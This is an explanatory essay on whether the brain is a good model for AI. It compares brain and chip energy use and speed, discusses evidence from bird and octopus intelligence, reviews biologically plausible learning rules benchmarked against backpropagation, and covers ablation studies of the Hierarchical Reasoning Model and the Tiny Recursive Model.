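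Moving information takes a lot of energy in both brains and chips. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* reports that long-distance communication in the human cortex uses 3.5 watts, while computation uses only 0.1. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* reports that a chip uses about 20 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules) to add two 32-bit numbers, and can use roughly 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory. Hardware designers therefore have a good reason to put memory close to computation, as the brain does, but they could also have learned this by measuring how much energy chips use.

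How much a builder should care about energy depends on the product. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. At 10¹² operations per joule, that would take 1,000 watts, 50 times what a brain uses, but at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost only 10 cents an hour. Energy matters much more for a robot that carries its own battery, or for a company that wants to run a billion copies, which would use more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates.

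### Speed and size

Electronics are much faster than neurons. Carlsmith cites recordings of human neurons firing up to about 450 times a second, while a modern chip completes more than a billion cycles a second. The fastest nerve fibres carry pulses at around 100 metres a second, while wires carry signals at more than 100 million metres a second. A pulse in those fibres therefore takes about a millisecond to travel ten centimetres, and an electrical signal takes less than a nanosecond.

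These speed limits come from cells. A nerve pulse travels by opening channels in the fibre's membrane one after another. Charged atoms flood through, and the cell then has to pump them back. Pumping takes energy, which is one reason most neurons fire far below their maximum rate. Carlsmith cites a 2003 estimate that an average of 1.8 pulses a second from each cortical neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13 pulses a second, the cortex would use more energy than the entire body normally does.

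Cannell sees the brain's slowness as a sensible use of a small energy budget. The same power can run a large memory slowly or a small one quickly, and an animal that learns throughout its life needs a large memory. That is a good explanation for animals, but a machine can have a larger energy budget. If every synaptic event used the same energy but happened a thousand times as often, a brain would draw 20 kilowatts and overheat. Engineers already cool racks of AI chips that draw 120 kilowatts, according to *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026). Such a rack still can't simply run a brain-sized network a thousand times faster than the brain, but the obstacle is moving the weights around, not removing the heat.

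The brain's slow parts also restrict the algorithms it can use. People can recognise about ten images a second. If each stage of neurons takes about ten milliseconds to respond, the brain has time for only about ten sequential steps per image. It compensates by doing a huge number of operations in parallel. Another algorithm might need far fewer operations in total, but have to perform 1,000 of them one after another. A brain would take ten seconds to run it, which is too long to notice a predator, so brains would not have evolved to use it. A chip could run those steps in well under a millisecond.

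The brain has a clear advantage in memory capacity. Olin-Ammentorp estimates its long-term capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes, which is 200 to 2,000 times what the largest of 170 AI chips and systems can hold. This is partly because brains use all three dimensions, while chips are mostly flat, which makes them easier to cool. *Making BREAD* adds that nerve cells connect mainly to their neighbours, with a few long-distance links that keep any two cells only a few connections apart. This saves space and energy.

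Physics allows much denser computers than brains or today's chips. Carlsmith cites a calculation that a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could perform up to 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, although its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. That limit is too remote to be useful. In practice, an engineer who runs out of room on one chip can connect thousands of them.

### Is the brain's algorithm a good one?

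Nobody knows the smallest amount of computation that intelligent behaviour requires, so intelligence has no equivalent of Landauer's limit. For some tasks, the brain is far from the best possible design. If a person takes a minute to multiply two nine-digit numbers, their brain uses 1,200 joules in that time, while a chip needs about 10⁻¹² joules for the multiplication itself. But our ancestors had no use for such calculations, so this is a poor test of what evolution could do.

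Vision is a fairer test, and Carlsmith tries to use it. An efficient image-recognition network needs about 10⁹ operations per image, or 10¹⁰ per second at human speed. Comparing this with the brain requires knowing what share of the visual cortex does the same job. The visual cortex also tracks movement, makes predictions and responds to what the animal is doing, so there may be no good answer.

Animals whose intelligence evolved separately from ours offer another kind of evidence. A design that evolved several times may be hard to avoid, but if evolution produced different designs that work equally well, a builder has more freedom.

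Crows and parrots lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, and much of the corresponding part of their brains consists of clusters of neurons. Yet in experiments that Auguste von Bayern and colleagues published in 2018, New Caledonian crows joined short pieces together to make a tool long enough to reach food. Keas, a kind of parrot, can use the proportions of tokens in two jars to judge which jar is more likely to yield a rewarding one. So a layered cortex isn't necessary for flexible problem-solving.

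Birds also suggest that living cells can do better than the mammalian brain. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in the brains of 28 bird species and found that a blue-and-yellow macaw has more neurons in its forebrain than a macaque monkey, although the macaw's whole brain weighs about a quarter as much. In 2022 Kaya von Eugen and colleagues reported that a pigeon's neurons use about a third as much glucose as a typical mammal's. A bird's neuron might do less work, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but these findings make it hard to believe that the human brain is close to a universal optimum for energy or size.

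The octopus, a more distant case, has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, which can control many of their own movements. Its memory depends partly on the vertical lobe, where about 1.8 million neurons pass signals to 25 million smaller ones, which converge on about 65,000 others. Tal Shomrat and colleagues reported in 2011 that the octopus and the cuttlefish share this layout but learn at different points in it. The synapses leading into the large middle layer grow stronger in the octopus, while those leading out of it grow stronger in the cuttlefish, so the same wiring can evidently support more than one way of learning.

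### Necessity, ancestry or shared constraints

Birds, octopuses and mammals may share a feature because intelligence requires it, because they inherited it from a common ancestor, or because the constraints of living tissue led them all to evolve it. Only the first explanation gives an AI designer a strong reason to copy the feature.

Inheritance explains the most basic similarities. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses already had neurons, synapses and many of the chemicals that carry signals between neurons. All its descendants built on these parts, so finding them in three intelligent groups of animals is hardly better evidence that intelligence requires them than finding them in one.

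It is harder to tell what birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor. In 2020 Martin Stacho and colleagues found that nerve fibres in parts of the forebrains of pigeons and owls cross at right angles, much as they do in the mammalian cortex. Both groups could have inherited this arrangement. But in 2025 Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared how the circuits that process sensory information develop in chickens, geckos and mice. They found that similar circuits form from cells that arise in different places and at different times in the embryo, which suggests that birds and mammals evolved them independently.

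A brain feature that evolved independently in birds and mammals isn't necessarily required for intelligence, because both groups evolved under similar constraints. Both have slow neurons and limited food, so both benefit from keeping the connections between neurons short, working in parallel and leaving most neurons silent at any moment. A machine with fast parts and plenty of electricity may not need any of these features.

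The octopus's vertical lobe may be an example of a more general design, since insects' mushroom bodies and the vertebrate cerebellum have a similar arrangement. In each, a signal spreads out over many more cells before converging again. Spreading patterns over more units makes similar patterns easier to tell apart, in software as well as in cells. Animals may share this arrangement partly because of common ancestry, but its usefulness in software gives AI designers a reason to try it that doesn't depend on biology.

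These animals are also all made of cells, so comparing them can't show how good a design without cells might be. None of them does mathematics or uses language as people do, so they are better evidence of what flexible animal behaviour requires than of what general intelligence as a whole requires.

### What to measure next

The brain could be nearly the best thinking device that living cells can form on 20 watts and still be far from the best that an engineer could build with much more power. If Cannell's argument is correct, it is a good reason to learn from the brain when designing a machine that must run on very little power. It is much less useful to a laboratory whose main problem is finding an algorithm that works.

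Neuroscientists could narrow the energy dispute by measuring how precise a synapse has to be. Cannell's figure for synapses assumes 8 bits, but Carlsmith cites a study that found at least 4.7 bits per synapse. At 4.7 bits, the number of charged particles falls from about 65,000 to about 700, which would make the minimum energy for the synapses about a hundred times lower. Experimenters could add random variation to the synapses of a small, well-understood circuit, such as one in a fly, and see how much the circuit tolerates before the animal's behaviour gets worse. Engineers could test the rest of Cannell's minimum-energy estimate by building a switch that erases bits reliably at a useful speed for much less than 40 *kT*, including the energy used by its controls.

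To test the brain's algorithm, researchers could train an artificial animal, such as a crow, to match a real one on a wide range of tasks, then shrink its network until its performance drops. They would compare the number of operations the smallest successful network needs with the number of synaptic events in the real animal's brain. If the artificial crow needed only a thousandth as many, the real crow's algorithm would be far from the best. If nobody could get below the real crow's number, that would be weaker evidence that the crow is near a limit, since engineers might have missed a better method.

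## Learning rules that neurons could carry out, tested against backpropagation

The most direct way to measure how much a biological constraint reduces a network's performance is to train two copies of the network on the same task and compare their errors. One copy learns by backpropagation and the other by a rule that real neurons could plausibly follow.

### Backpropagation in a network with three weights

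*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. The network that models this has one input unit for the sight of the river, one hidden unit, and two output units, one for the sound and one for the smell. All three weights start at 1, and each unit adds up its weighted inputs. When the bear sees the river, the input is 1, so the hidden unit and both outputs are also 1. But the bear has an injured ear, so it smells salmon and hears nothing. The correct outputs are therefore 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

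With a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation works as follows.

1. Subtract each output from its target. The error is −1 for the sound and 0 for the smell.
2. Change each output weight by the learning rate times the error times the hidden unit's activity. The sound weight changes by 0.2 × (−1) × 1 = −0.2, and the smell weight stays the same.
3. Work out the hidden unit's error by multiplying each output's error by the weight leading to that output, then adding the results. This gives (−1) × 1 + 0 × 1 = −1.
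4. Change the first weight by the learning rate times the hidden unit's error times the input, or 0.2 × (−1) × 1 = −0.2.

The next time the bear sees the river, the hidden unit is at 0.8, the sound output at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the smell output at 0.8. Half the sum of the squared errors has fallen from 0.5 to 0.22. The smell prediction was correct before but is now worse, because it also depends on the first weight.

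In a deeper network, the program repeats step 3 for each layer, working back towards the input. One backward pass finds the best direction for every weight. Without it, a programmer could change each weight slightly and measure the change in error, but a network with a million weights would need a million forward passes for a single update.

### Why real neurons seem unable to do this

In step 3, the hidden unit's error depends on the weights that lead out of it. An output error of −1 gives the hidden unit an error of −1 through a weight of 1, but only −0.5 through a weight of 0.5. Synapses generally carry signals one way, so in a brain the error would have to return through a separate connection of exactly the same strength, which would have to change whenever the original did. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem, and they have no evidence that brains keep such matching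 connections.

The errors also have to travel back without disturbing the activity they are meant to correct. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) point out in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* that in real brains, feedback from one group of neurons affects how others fire. A neuron also can't send a negative number of pulses to signal a negative error.

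Steps 2 and 4 use the activity from the forward pass. A computer stores that activity in memory until the errors arrive, but by then a neuron may already be responding to something else. Backpropagation also alternates between a forward and a backward phase, while brain circuits run continuously with no clear division between acting and learning, according to *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026).

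These objections may have answers. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* proposes a cortical circuit that learns continuously, without separate phases, and describes measurements that could distinguish it from rival theories. Most of the alternatives below address only some of the objections.

### Random return connections and learned inverses

In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can learn even if its return connections don't match the forward ones. Their rule, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights. The forward weights gradually align with these return weights, which gives the hidden units useful error signals.

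A chain of three units shows why. The input and the target are both 1, the first weight is 0.1 and the second is −0.1. The output is too low and the second weight is negative, so backpropagation would lower the first weight. Feedback alignment with a return weight of 1 raises it instead. This makes the hidden unit more active, and the second weight then rises faster because its changes are proportional to that activity. With a learning rate of 0.2, the second weight turns positive on the third step, and from then on the return signal has the right sign.

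Feedback alignment solves the weight transport problem, but it still needs a separate pathway for positive and negative errors. In a variant called sign symmetry, each return connection has the same sign as the matching forward connection but not the same strength. Etter reports that networks trained this way have approached backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet in some cases.

Target propagation sends desired activities back through the network instead of errors. Each layer has return connections that learn to reconstruct its input from its output. After a forward pass, the program sets the output to the right answer and uses the return connections to compute the activity in each earlier layer that would have produced it. Each layer then adjusts its own weights to bring its activity closer to that target.

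The reconstructions are imperfect, so they can give a layer the wrong target. Suppose a layer doubles its input, so an activity of 2 becomes 4, and the target for its output is 6. A perfect inverse would halve that target to 3, but a return connection that has learned to multiply by 0.4 gives 2.4. Even when the output of 4 is already correct, the return connection gives 1.6 instead of 2, which disrupts a layer that needed no change. Difference target propagation corrects for this by adding only the change in the reconstruction to the current activity. The target for the input becomes 2 + (2.4 − 1.6) = 2.8, and it stays at 2 when the output is correct.

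Plain target propagation also gives every photograph of a dog the same targets, because they all have the same label. This is a problem in early layers, which should register different colours and outlines. The original version of difference target propagation avoided part of this problem by using backpropagation to set the target for the next-to-last layer, even though the method was meant to avoid backpropagation.

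### Letting activity settle before weights change

Predictive coding is a theory that the cortex learns by reducing errors in its predictions. In the networks that test it, a unit's error is the difference between its activity and what the previous layer predicts. The network's "energy" is half the sum of the squared errors. During learning, the inputs and outputs stay fixed at their observed values while the hidden activity changes until the energy stops falling. The weights change only after that, each in proportion to the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other, both of which a synapse could in principle access.

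In the bear's network, the outputs are now fixed at 0 and 1, and the energy for a hidden activity *h* is

½(*h* − 1)² + ½(0 − *h*)² + ½(1 − *h*)².

The total squared error is lowest at *h* = 2/3. The error is then −1/3 at the hidden unit, −2/3 at the sound unit and +1/3 at the smell unit. Because the hidden unit is now less active, the smell weight rises to compensate. With the same learning rate of 0.2, the next prediction is 0.85 for the sound and 0.97 for the smell. Backpropagation corrected the sound prediction faster, but it lowered the smell prediction by 0.56 for every 1.00 it took off the sound prediction, compared with 0.17 for predictive coding.

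Predictive coding still needs matching forward and return weights. Song and colleagues reply that the learning rule changes both weights by the same amount, so weights that start equal stay equal. If synapses also decay over time, any initial differences should fade.

In equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, the network first settles with only its input fixed. The program then nudges the outputs slightly towards the target and lets the network settle again. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two settled states, divided by the strength of the nudge. The rule works for any system that settles into a low-energy state, including some electrical circuits.

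If the nudge is small enough, equilibrium propagation makes the same weight changes as backpropagation. In the bear's network, using the energy from predictive coding, a nudge of strength 0.01 gives the hidden unit an error signal of −0.97, close to the −1 from backpropagation. Combining this nudge with an equal one away from the target gives −1.001. Holding the outputs firmly at their targets gave −1/3, so it produces a different kind of learning from backpropagation.

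### Learning from two forward passes

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, has no backward pass. Each layer changes its own weights to raise its "goodness", the sum of its squared activities, on real data and lower it on false data. A layer with activities of 2 and 1, for example, has a goodness of 5. A programmer can make both kinds of data by writing a label into the corner of each image, using the right label for the real examples and a wrong one for the false examples.

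Each layer scales its activity to a standard length before passing it on. Otherwise the next layer could use the previous layer's goodness directly and learn nothing new. To classify an image, the program tries every label and picks the one with the highest total goodness.

The algorithm doesn't need return connections or stored activity, but it needs a source of false data. Hinton reported an error rate of about 1.4% on handwritten digits, similar to backpropagation's. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, the algorithm misclassified about 41%, compared with 37% to 39% for backpropagation. Its main weakness is that learning in later layers can't affect what earlier layers learn.

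### How the rules did in 2018

By 2018 several biologically motivated rules had done well on small tasks, but researchers had hardly tested them on large ones. Bartunov and colleagues, including Hinton and Lillicrap, ran those tests. They chose network designs by hand to suit target propagation, then searched separately for the best training settings for each rule. This should have favoured target propagation over backpropagation.

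They mostly used locally connected networks. Each unit in these networks takes input from a small patch of the image, as in a convolutional network, but has its own weights, as a real neuron would. The table shows the percentage of test images that these networks misclassified. Where Bartunov and colleagues tried two training schedules, it shows the better result.

| Learning rule | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
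|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.17 | 32.41 | 71.43 |
| Feedback alignment | 1.26 | 37.44 | 93.08 |
| Difference target propagation | 1.46 | 39.47 | 98.34 |
| The same, with no backpropagation in any layer | 1.90 | 45.66 | 99.28 |

Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the strictest rule had learned almost nothing. The gap between backpropagation and feedback alignment grew from 0.09 percentage points on digits to 5 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 22 on ImageNet. Someone who had tested only on digits would have concluded that biological plausibility barely reduced accuracy.

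Giving up shared weights by itself raised the error rate. An ordinary convolutional network trained by backpropagation misclassified 63.93% of ImageNet images, 7.5 percentage points fewer than the locally connected one. On CIFAR-10, the difference was only half a point.

Bartunov and colleagues warn against concluding that target propagation can't work on ImageNet, because engineers had spent years finding network designs, starting weights and training methods that suit backpropagation, and nobody had done the same for the alternatives. They also acknowledge that a brain might learn with a weaker rule, helped by innate structure. But whatever the reason for the poor results, an engineer who had adopted one of these rules in 2018 would have had a much worse image classifier than one trained with backpropagation.

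### The gap in 2026

Researchers have since closed much of the gap on images. In *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, Sankar Vinayak E P and Srinivasan (2025) reached 93.92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with equilibrium propagation, comparable to that of a network of the same depth trained by backpropagation. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) brought deep predictive coding networks close to backpropagation on image classification, using two new techniques to keep training stable. Later that year, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) described training networks of more than 100 layers on simple tasks, but said the main challenge was still to train networks of ten or more layers on ImageNet.

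Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) met that challenge in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. They trained a ten-layer convolutional network on 1.28 million full-size images. It misclassified 33.81% of test images, against 32.35% for the same network trained by backpropagation. That gap of about 1.5 points is much smaller than the 22-point gap of 2018. When each network was allowed five guesses per image, the error rates were 13.23% and 12.20% for backpropagation.

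The two figures measure different constraints, though. Kerjan and colleagues used convolutions, so their network shares weights in a way that brains can't. Their most accurate method compares a nudge towards the target with a nudge away from it, so the network must store one settled state while it finds the other. Using only one nudge per image, in a random direction, raised the error to 34.73%. In their tests on a smaller network, the best number of settling steps equalled the number of layers, so a ten-layer network would need about ten steps for each nudge, whereas backpropagation needs one backward pass.

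Their nudges were also tiny, which is when equilibrium propagation imitates backpropagation. The result is good evidence that a physical system that settles into equilibrium could learn nearly as well as a network trained by backpropagation. But it is not evidence that biology offers engineers a better principle, because the closer the method's weight changes get to backpropagation's, the more closely its results should match.

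A ten-layer image classifier is also small by current standards, and large language models still rely on backpropagation. The closest test on language, *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (Moon, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026), divided transformers into blocks and let no error signal cross from one block to another. Backpropagation still ran inside each block, so the method isn't biologically plausible, but it shows what happens when errors can't travel back through the whole network.

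In a model with about 400 million weights, the loss was 2.418 with ordinary training. It was 0.027 (1.1%) higher with two blocks and 0.062 (2.6%) higher with four. By the earlier scaling law, with its exponent of 0.05, ordinary training could match the four-block model using about 40% less computation. Each block except the last also needs a temporary output layer during training, and these layers add 48% to the computation. By this rough estimate, the four-block method needs about two and a half times as much computation for the same loss.

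Moon and colleagues also found a likely reason. The first block alone did almost as well as the whole model. Each block learned to predict the next token by itself and did little to produce output that the blocks above could use, a weakness forward-forward shares. With four blocks, the penalty was smaller in the 400-million-weight model than in the 125-million-weight one, which is encouraging. But with two blocks, the larger model had a slightly bigger penalty in two of the three versions they tried, and they trained each version only once.

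### Conditions in which settling first may be better

Song and colleagues dispute the assumption behind all of these tests, that backpropagation sets the standard and a plausible rule can at best equal it. They think the brain's way of learning is better than backpropagation in the conditions animals face, and that researchers who use tiny nudges to imitate backpropagation lose that advantage. In the alternative, which they call "prospective configuration", neurons first settle into the activity they should have after learning, and the synapses then change to make that activity permanent.

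The bear shows the main advantage, which is that learning one thing does less damage to another. Song and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger networks, tuning the learning rate separately for each rule. Most of their tests used pictures of clothing in ten categories and networks with 32 units in each hidden layer. Predictive coding did better than backpropagation when

- the network updated its weights after every image instead of averaging over a batch;
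- it had only a few training images per category;
- it alternated between two tasks, each with five kinds of clothing, switching every four updates;
- the meanings of five of the ten outputs changed at regular intervals.

The advantage was especially large when the meanings changed. Predictive coding also earned more reward on three standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and made fewer errors with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues show these gains as curves but give no overall figure. *Neuroscience-Inspired Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2025) tested a related method, in which a network rehearses earlier tasks while learning new ones. Networks that used predictive coding retained the earlier tasks 15.3% better on average than networks that used backpropagation.

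Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, explain where the advantage comes from. Let *r* be the list of output errors. In a network whose units only add up their inputs, backpropagation reduces ½*r*ᵀ*r*, half the sum of the squared errors. Predictive coding instead reduces

½*r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*,

where the matrix *S* depends on the weights between the hidden layers and the output. In backpropagation, those weights distort the correction, so it spills over into outputs that were already right. Multiplying by *S*⁻¹ cancels much of the distortion. For the bear, it turns the output errors from −1 and 0 into −2/3 and +1/3, the same errors that the network reached by settling.

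According to this theory, the advantage should be greatest in deep or narrow networks and in networks that have already had some training. The last case could matter a great deal, because companies want to teach new facts to models that are already trained. But the theory covers only networks without the nonlinear steps that make deep learning powerful, and the experiments that go beyond it are small.

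Song and colleagues also compare the rules with human behaviour. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, the force that belonged with blue sometimes appeared with red. After feeling this, people moved differently the next time they saw blue, as if they had recognised the blue situation from the force alone. A network with six connections reproduced this change when trained with predictive coding but not with backpropagation. This is some evidence that brains don't simply approximate backpropagation, although such a small network leaves many other explanations open.

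Engineers have two reasons to be cautious about the gains. Song and colleagues kept their networks small because very large ones pass 95% accuracy on the clothing images with either rule, which leaves little room for a difference. The advantage may therefore not matter in larger networks, at least on easy tasks. Settling also takes time, usually about 60 steps per update, so a network could learn from fewer examples and still use far more computation. Song and colleagues reply that settling could be much faster if the weights changed during it or if it ran on an analogue device.

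Natural-gradient methods, which engineers derived from statistics rather than biology, also reduce this kind of interference by adjusting each update for the way weights affect one another. Oliviers and colleagues show that their improved version of predictive coding amounts to a natural-gradient method, and they concede that it uses calculations a brain probably couldn't perform. Predictive coding would have to beat these methods too before anyone could credit the biological constraint.

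### What rejecting backpropagation would have cost

Researchers popularised backpropagation in 1986, and within three years Stephen Grossberg and Francis Crick had both objected that brains couldn't do it. If AI researchers had treated biological plausibility as a requirement and abandoned the method, they would have lost the means of training AlexNet, AlphaGo and every large language model. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation came close to backpropagation on full-size ImageNet only in 2026, on computers far more powerful than any available when Crick objected in 1989.

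This may overstate the loss. If nobody had been allowed to use backpropagation, many more people would have worked on the alternatives, and they might have succeeded sooner. But backpropagation greatly helped the people who did develop the alternatives. It provided a score to aim for, network designs known to work and, in equilibrium propagation, a mathematical standard to approximate, none of which they would have had under a strict ban.

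The objection was also partly wrong about what a plausible rule needs, since feedback alignment showed that errors can be useful without exact copies of the forward weights. Requiring biological plausibility in 1989 would have excluded the field's most useful method because of a belief about the brain that nobody had established. The same belief was much more useful as a source of ideas, and it led researchers to all the rules in this section.

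### What would count as the constraint paying off

A rule that only matches backpropagation would interest neuroscientists, but it would give engineers no reason to switch unless it also made training more convenient or take fewer resources. Moon and colleagues' method is more convenient in one respect. Dividing the larger model into four blocks cut the memory each machine needed from 29.2 to at most 15.8 gigabytes, and the machines no longer had to send errors to one another. That could help people train a model on many modest computers with slow connections, though at present it requires extra computation. Hardware that settles by itself could also give engineers a reason to switch, but Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether predictive coding would run efficiently on any such hardware.

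For general intelligence, the most valuable result would be better learning from experience. Researchers could train language models of several sizes in the ordinary way, then teach copies of each a series of new subjects from a handful of documents, updating the weights after every document. Some copies would learn with predictive coding, some with backpropagation and some with a natural-gradient method. The researchers would measure how much each copy learned and forgot, counting every settling step as computation. If predictive coding did better with the same amount of computation, and its advantage held or grew in the larger models, a biological constraint would have led to a learning method that engineers needed and had not found by other means.

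## Brain-inspired architectures and spiking chips in practice

Builders who credit a good result to a system's brain-like feature are claiming that the feature caused it. A benchmark score alone can't show this. The evidence has to come from an ablation, or from a comparison with a system that lacks the feature but matches the original in size, data and computation.

### A slow module and a fast one

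The most widely discussed brain-inspired design of 2025 was the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network that solves puzzles on a grid. It has 27 million weights, whereas large language models have billions. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) start from the finding that higher areas of the cortex work on slower timescales than lower ones. They also cite slow theta brain waves (4 to 8 a second) and fast gamma waves (30 to 100 a second). HRM therefore has a slow module for planning and a fast module for details, though Wang and colleagues say that neither corresponds to a particular brain wave. Both modules are four-layer transformers of the same design.

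The model works on a puzzle as follows.

1. The fast module updates its internal state twice, using the puzzle, its own previous state and the slow module's state.
2. The slow module updates its state once, using what the fast module has reached.
3. The model repeats steps 1 and 2, then reads an answer from the slow module's state.
4. It either stops or makes another pass, starting from the states it has reached. It can make up to 16 passes.

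HRM stores weights for only eight layers, but each pass runs a four-layer module six times, so 16 passes amount to a network 384 layers deep. Training corrects the weights after every pass. Errors travel back only through the last update of each module. Wang and colleagues call this shortcut more biologically plausible than ordinary backpropagation through a recurrent network, which requires storing every earlier state.

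ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 5%. An ordinary transformer of HRM's size scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the two modules, because HRM also had a mechanism for deciding when to stop.

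Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance to the brain inside the trained model. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along direction *i*. Activity that varies equally in 30 directions has a ratio of 30. The slow module's ratio was 90 and the fast module's was 30, so the slow module's was three times as high. In the mouse cortex, the ratio is about 2.25 times as high in higher areas as in lower ones. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational, and the ablations that followed show why the warning was needed.

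### Which part did the work

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, first tested HRM on puzzles the model's developers had never seen. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025, calls the 32% impressive for such a small model. It then reports the effects of changing one part at a time.

They replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of that gap. The repeated passes made a much bigger difference. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from training with repeated passes. A model trained that way scored over 15 points higher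 even when allowed only one pass to answer.

HRM's developers link the correction after every pass to evidence that brain rhythms control when learning occurs, and adaptive stopping to the psychological distinction between fast and slow thinking. They could therefore reply that the repeated passes came from the brain too. But, as ARC Prize points out, engineers had already combined a refinement loop with adaptive stopping in the Universal Transformer, which they built years before HRM.

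ARC Prize also found that HRM depends on a label attached to each puzzle. When the model solves a test puzzle, it receives the input grid and the label but not the example pairs. It must learn what each label means during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle with a new label. Its training data include the test puzzles' example pairs, but not the answers it must give. When the researchers trained it on those pairs alone, without the 560 other tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% in the full run. Most of its score therefore came from fitting the particular tasks on the test. HRM's makers told ARC Prize that an earlier version did take the examples as input, which worked well on larger datasets but worse than labels on ARC's small one.

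Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers. The resulting model performed as well as HRM or slightly better, and took 1 hour 48 minutes to run instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also question how special HRM's training shortcut is. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also avoid sending errors back through the whole sequence of steps, though they weren't designed to resemble a brain. In HRM, errors still travel back through each module's layers, so the shortcut answers only one of the objections to backpropagation.

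### The same idea without the biology

In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), a researcher at Samsung, kept the repeated passes but dropped the biological rationale. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network for both jobs. It still has two internal states, but she interprets the slow one as the current answer and the fast one as working notes. The network revises its notes several times, then revises its answer, and repeats. The model needs the notes to retain how it reached its answer, and storing the answer separately means the notes don't have to hold it too.

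TRM has 7 million weights, about a quarter as many as HRM, and scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that TRM won first place in the competition's paper awards. The far larger Grok-4 had already scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1, higher than either small model.

Her ablations used Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles with only 1,000 training examples.

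| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with seven internal states | 77.6% |
| TRM with one internal state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

The shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended as more biologically plausible lowered accuracy by 31 points, more than any other change. Using separate networks lowered it by five. The comparison with HRM somewhat overstates TRM's advantage, because the Sudoku version of TRM also replaced the transformer's attention operation with a simpler one that suits small grids. With attention, TRM solved 74.7% of the puzzles.

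TRM inherited HRM's dependence on labels. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that giving it a wrong or blank label reduced its accuracy to zero. About 11 points of its score came from a vote over 1,000 answers to altered versions of each puzzle. These results limit what either model can contribute to general intelligence, regardless of which components account for its performance.

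### Does working at two speeds help at all?

Later experiments separate three features that HRM had combined: repeated computation, separate modules and different speeds.

Repeated computation helps on some puzzles. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained several designs on the same data and evaluated them the same way. A network without repetition solved 18% of the Sudokus and 8% of the mazes, while HRM solved 50% and 71%. The gap was much smaller on ARC-AGI-1, where the network without repetition scored 33.5% and HRM scored 40.3%.

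Separate modules had no consistent advantage. With the same number of weights, a shared module did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a recurrent transformer with a single state slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku. They also interfered with HRM's internal states as it worked. In Sudoku, the slow state held the developing solution. In mazes, the unfinished path was mainly in the fast state, and replacing that state with one from another maze made about half of the valid paths invalid. The modules do take on different roles, but these vary by task rather than staying fixed as planner and worker.

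Different speeds have better support. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, gave a network one state made of 512 numbers that change at different rates. Each number *s* follows the rule

*s* ← (1 − *a*)*s* + *a* × *new output*.

When *a* is 1, the number copies the latest output. When *a* is 1/49, an output from 30 steps ago still has 54% of its original weight, compared with 1% when *a* is 1/7. The network reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers.

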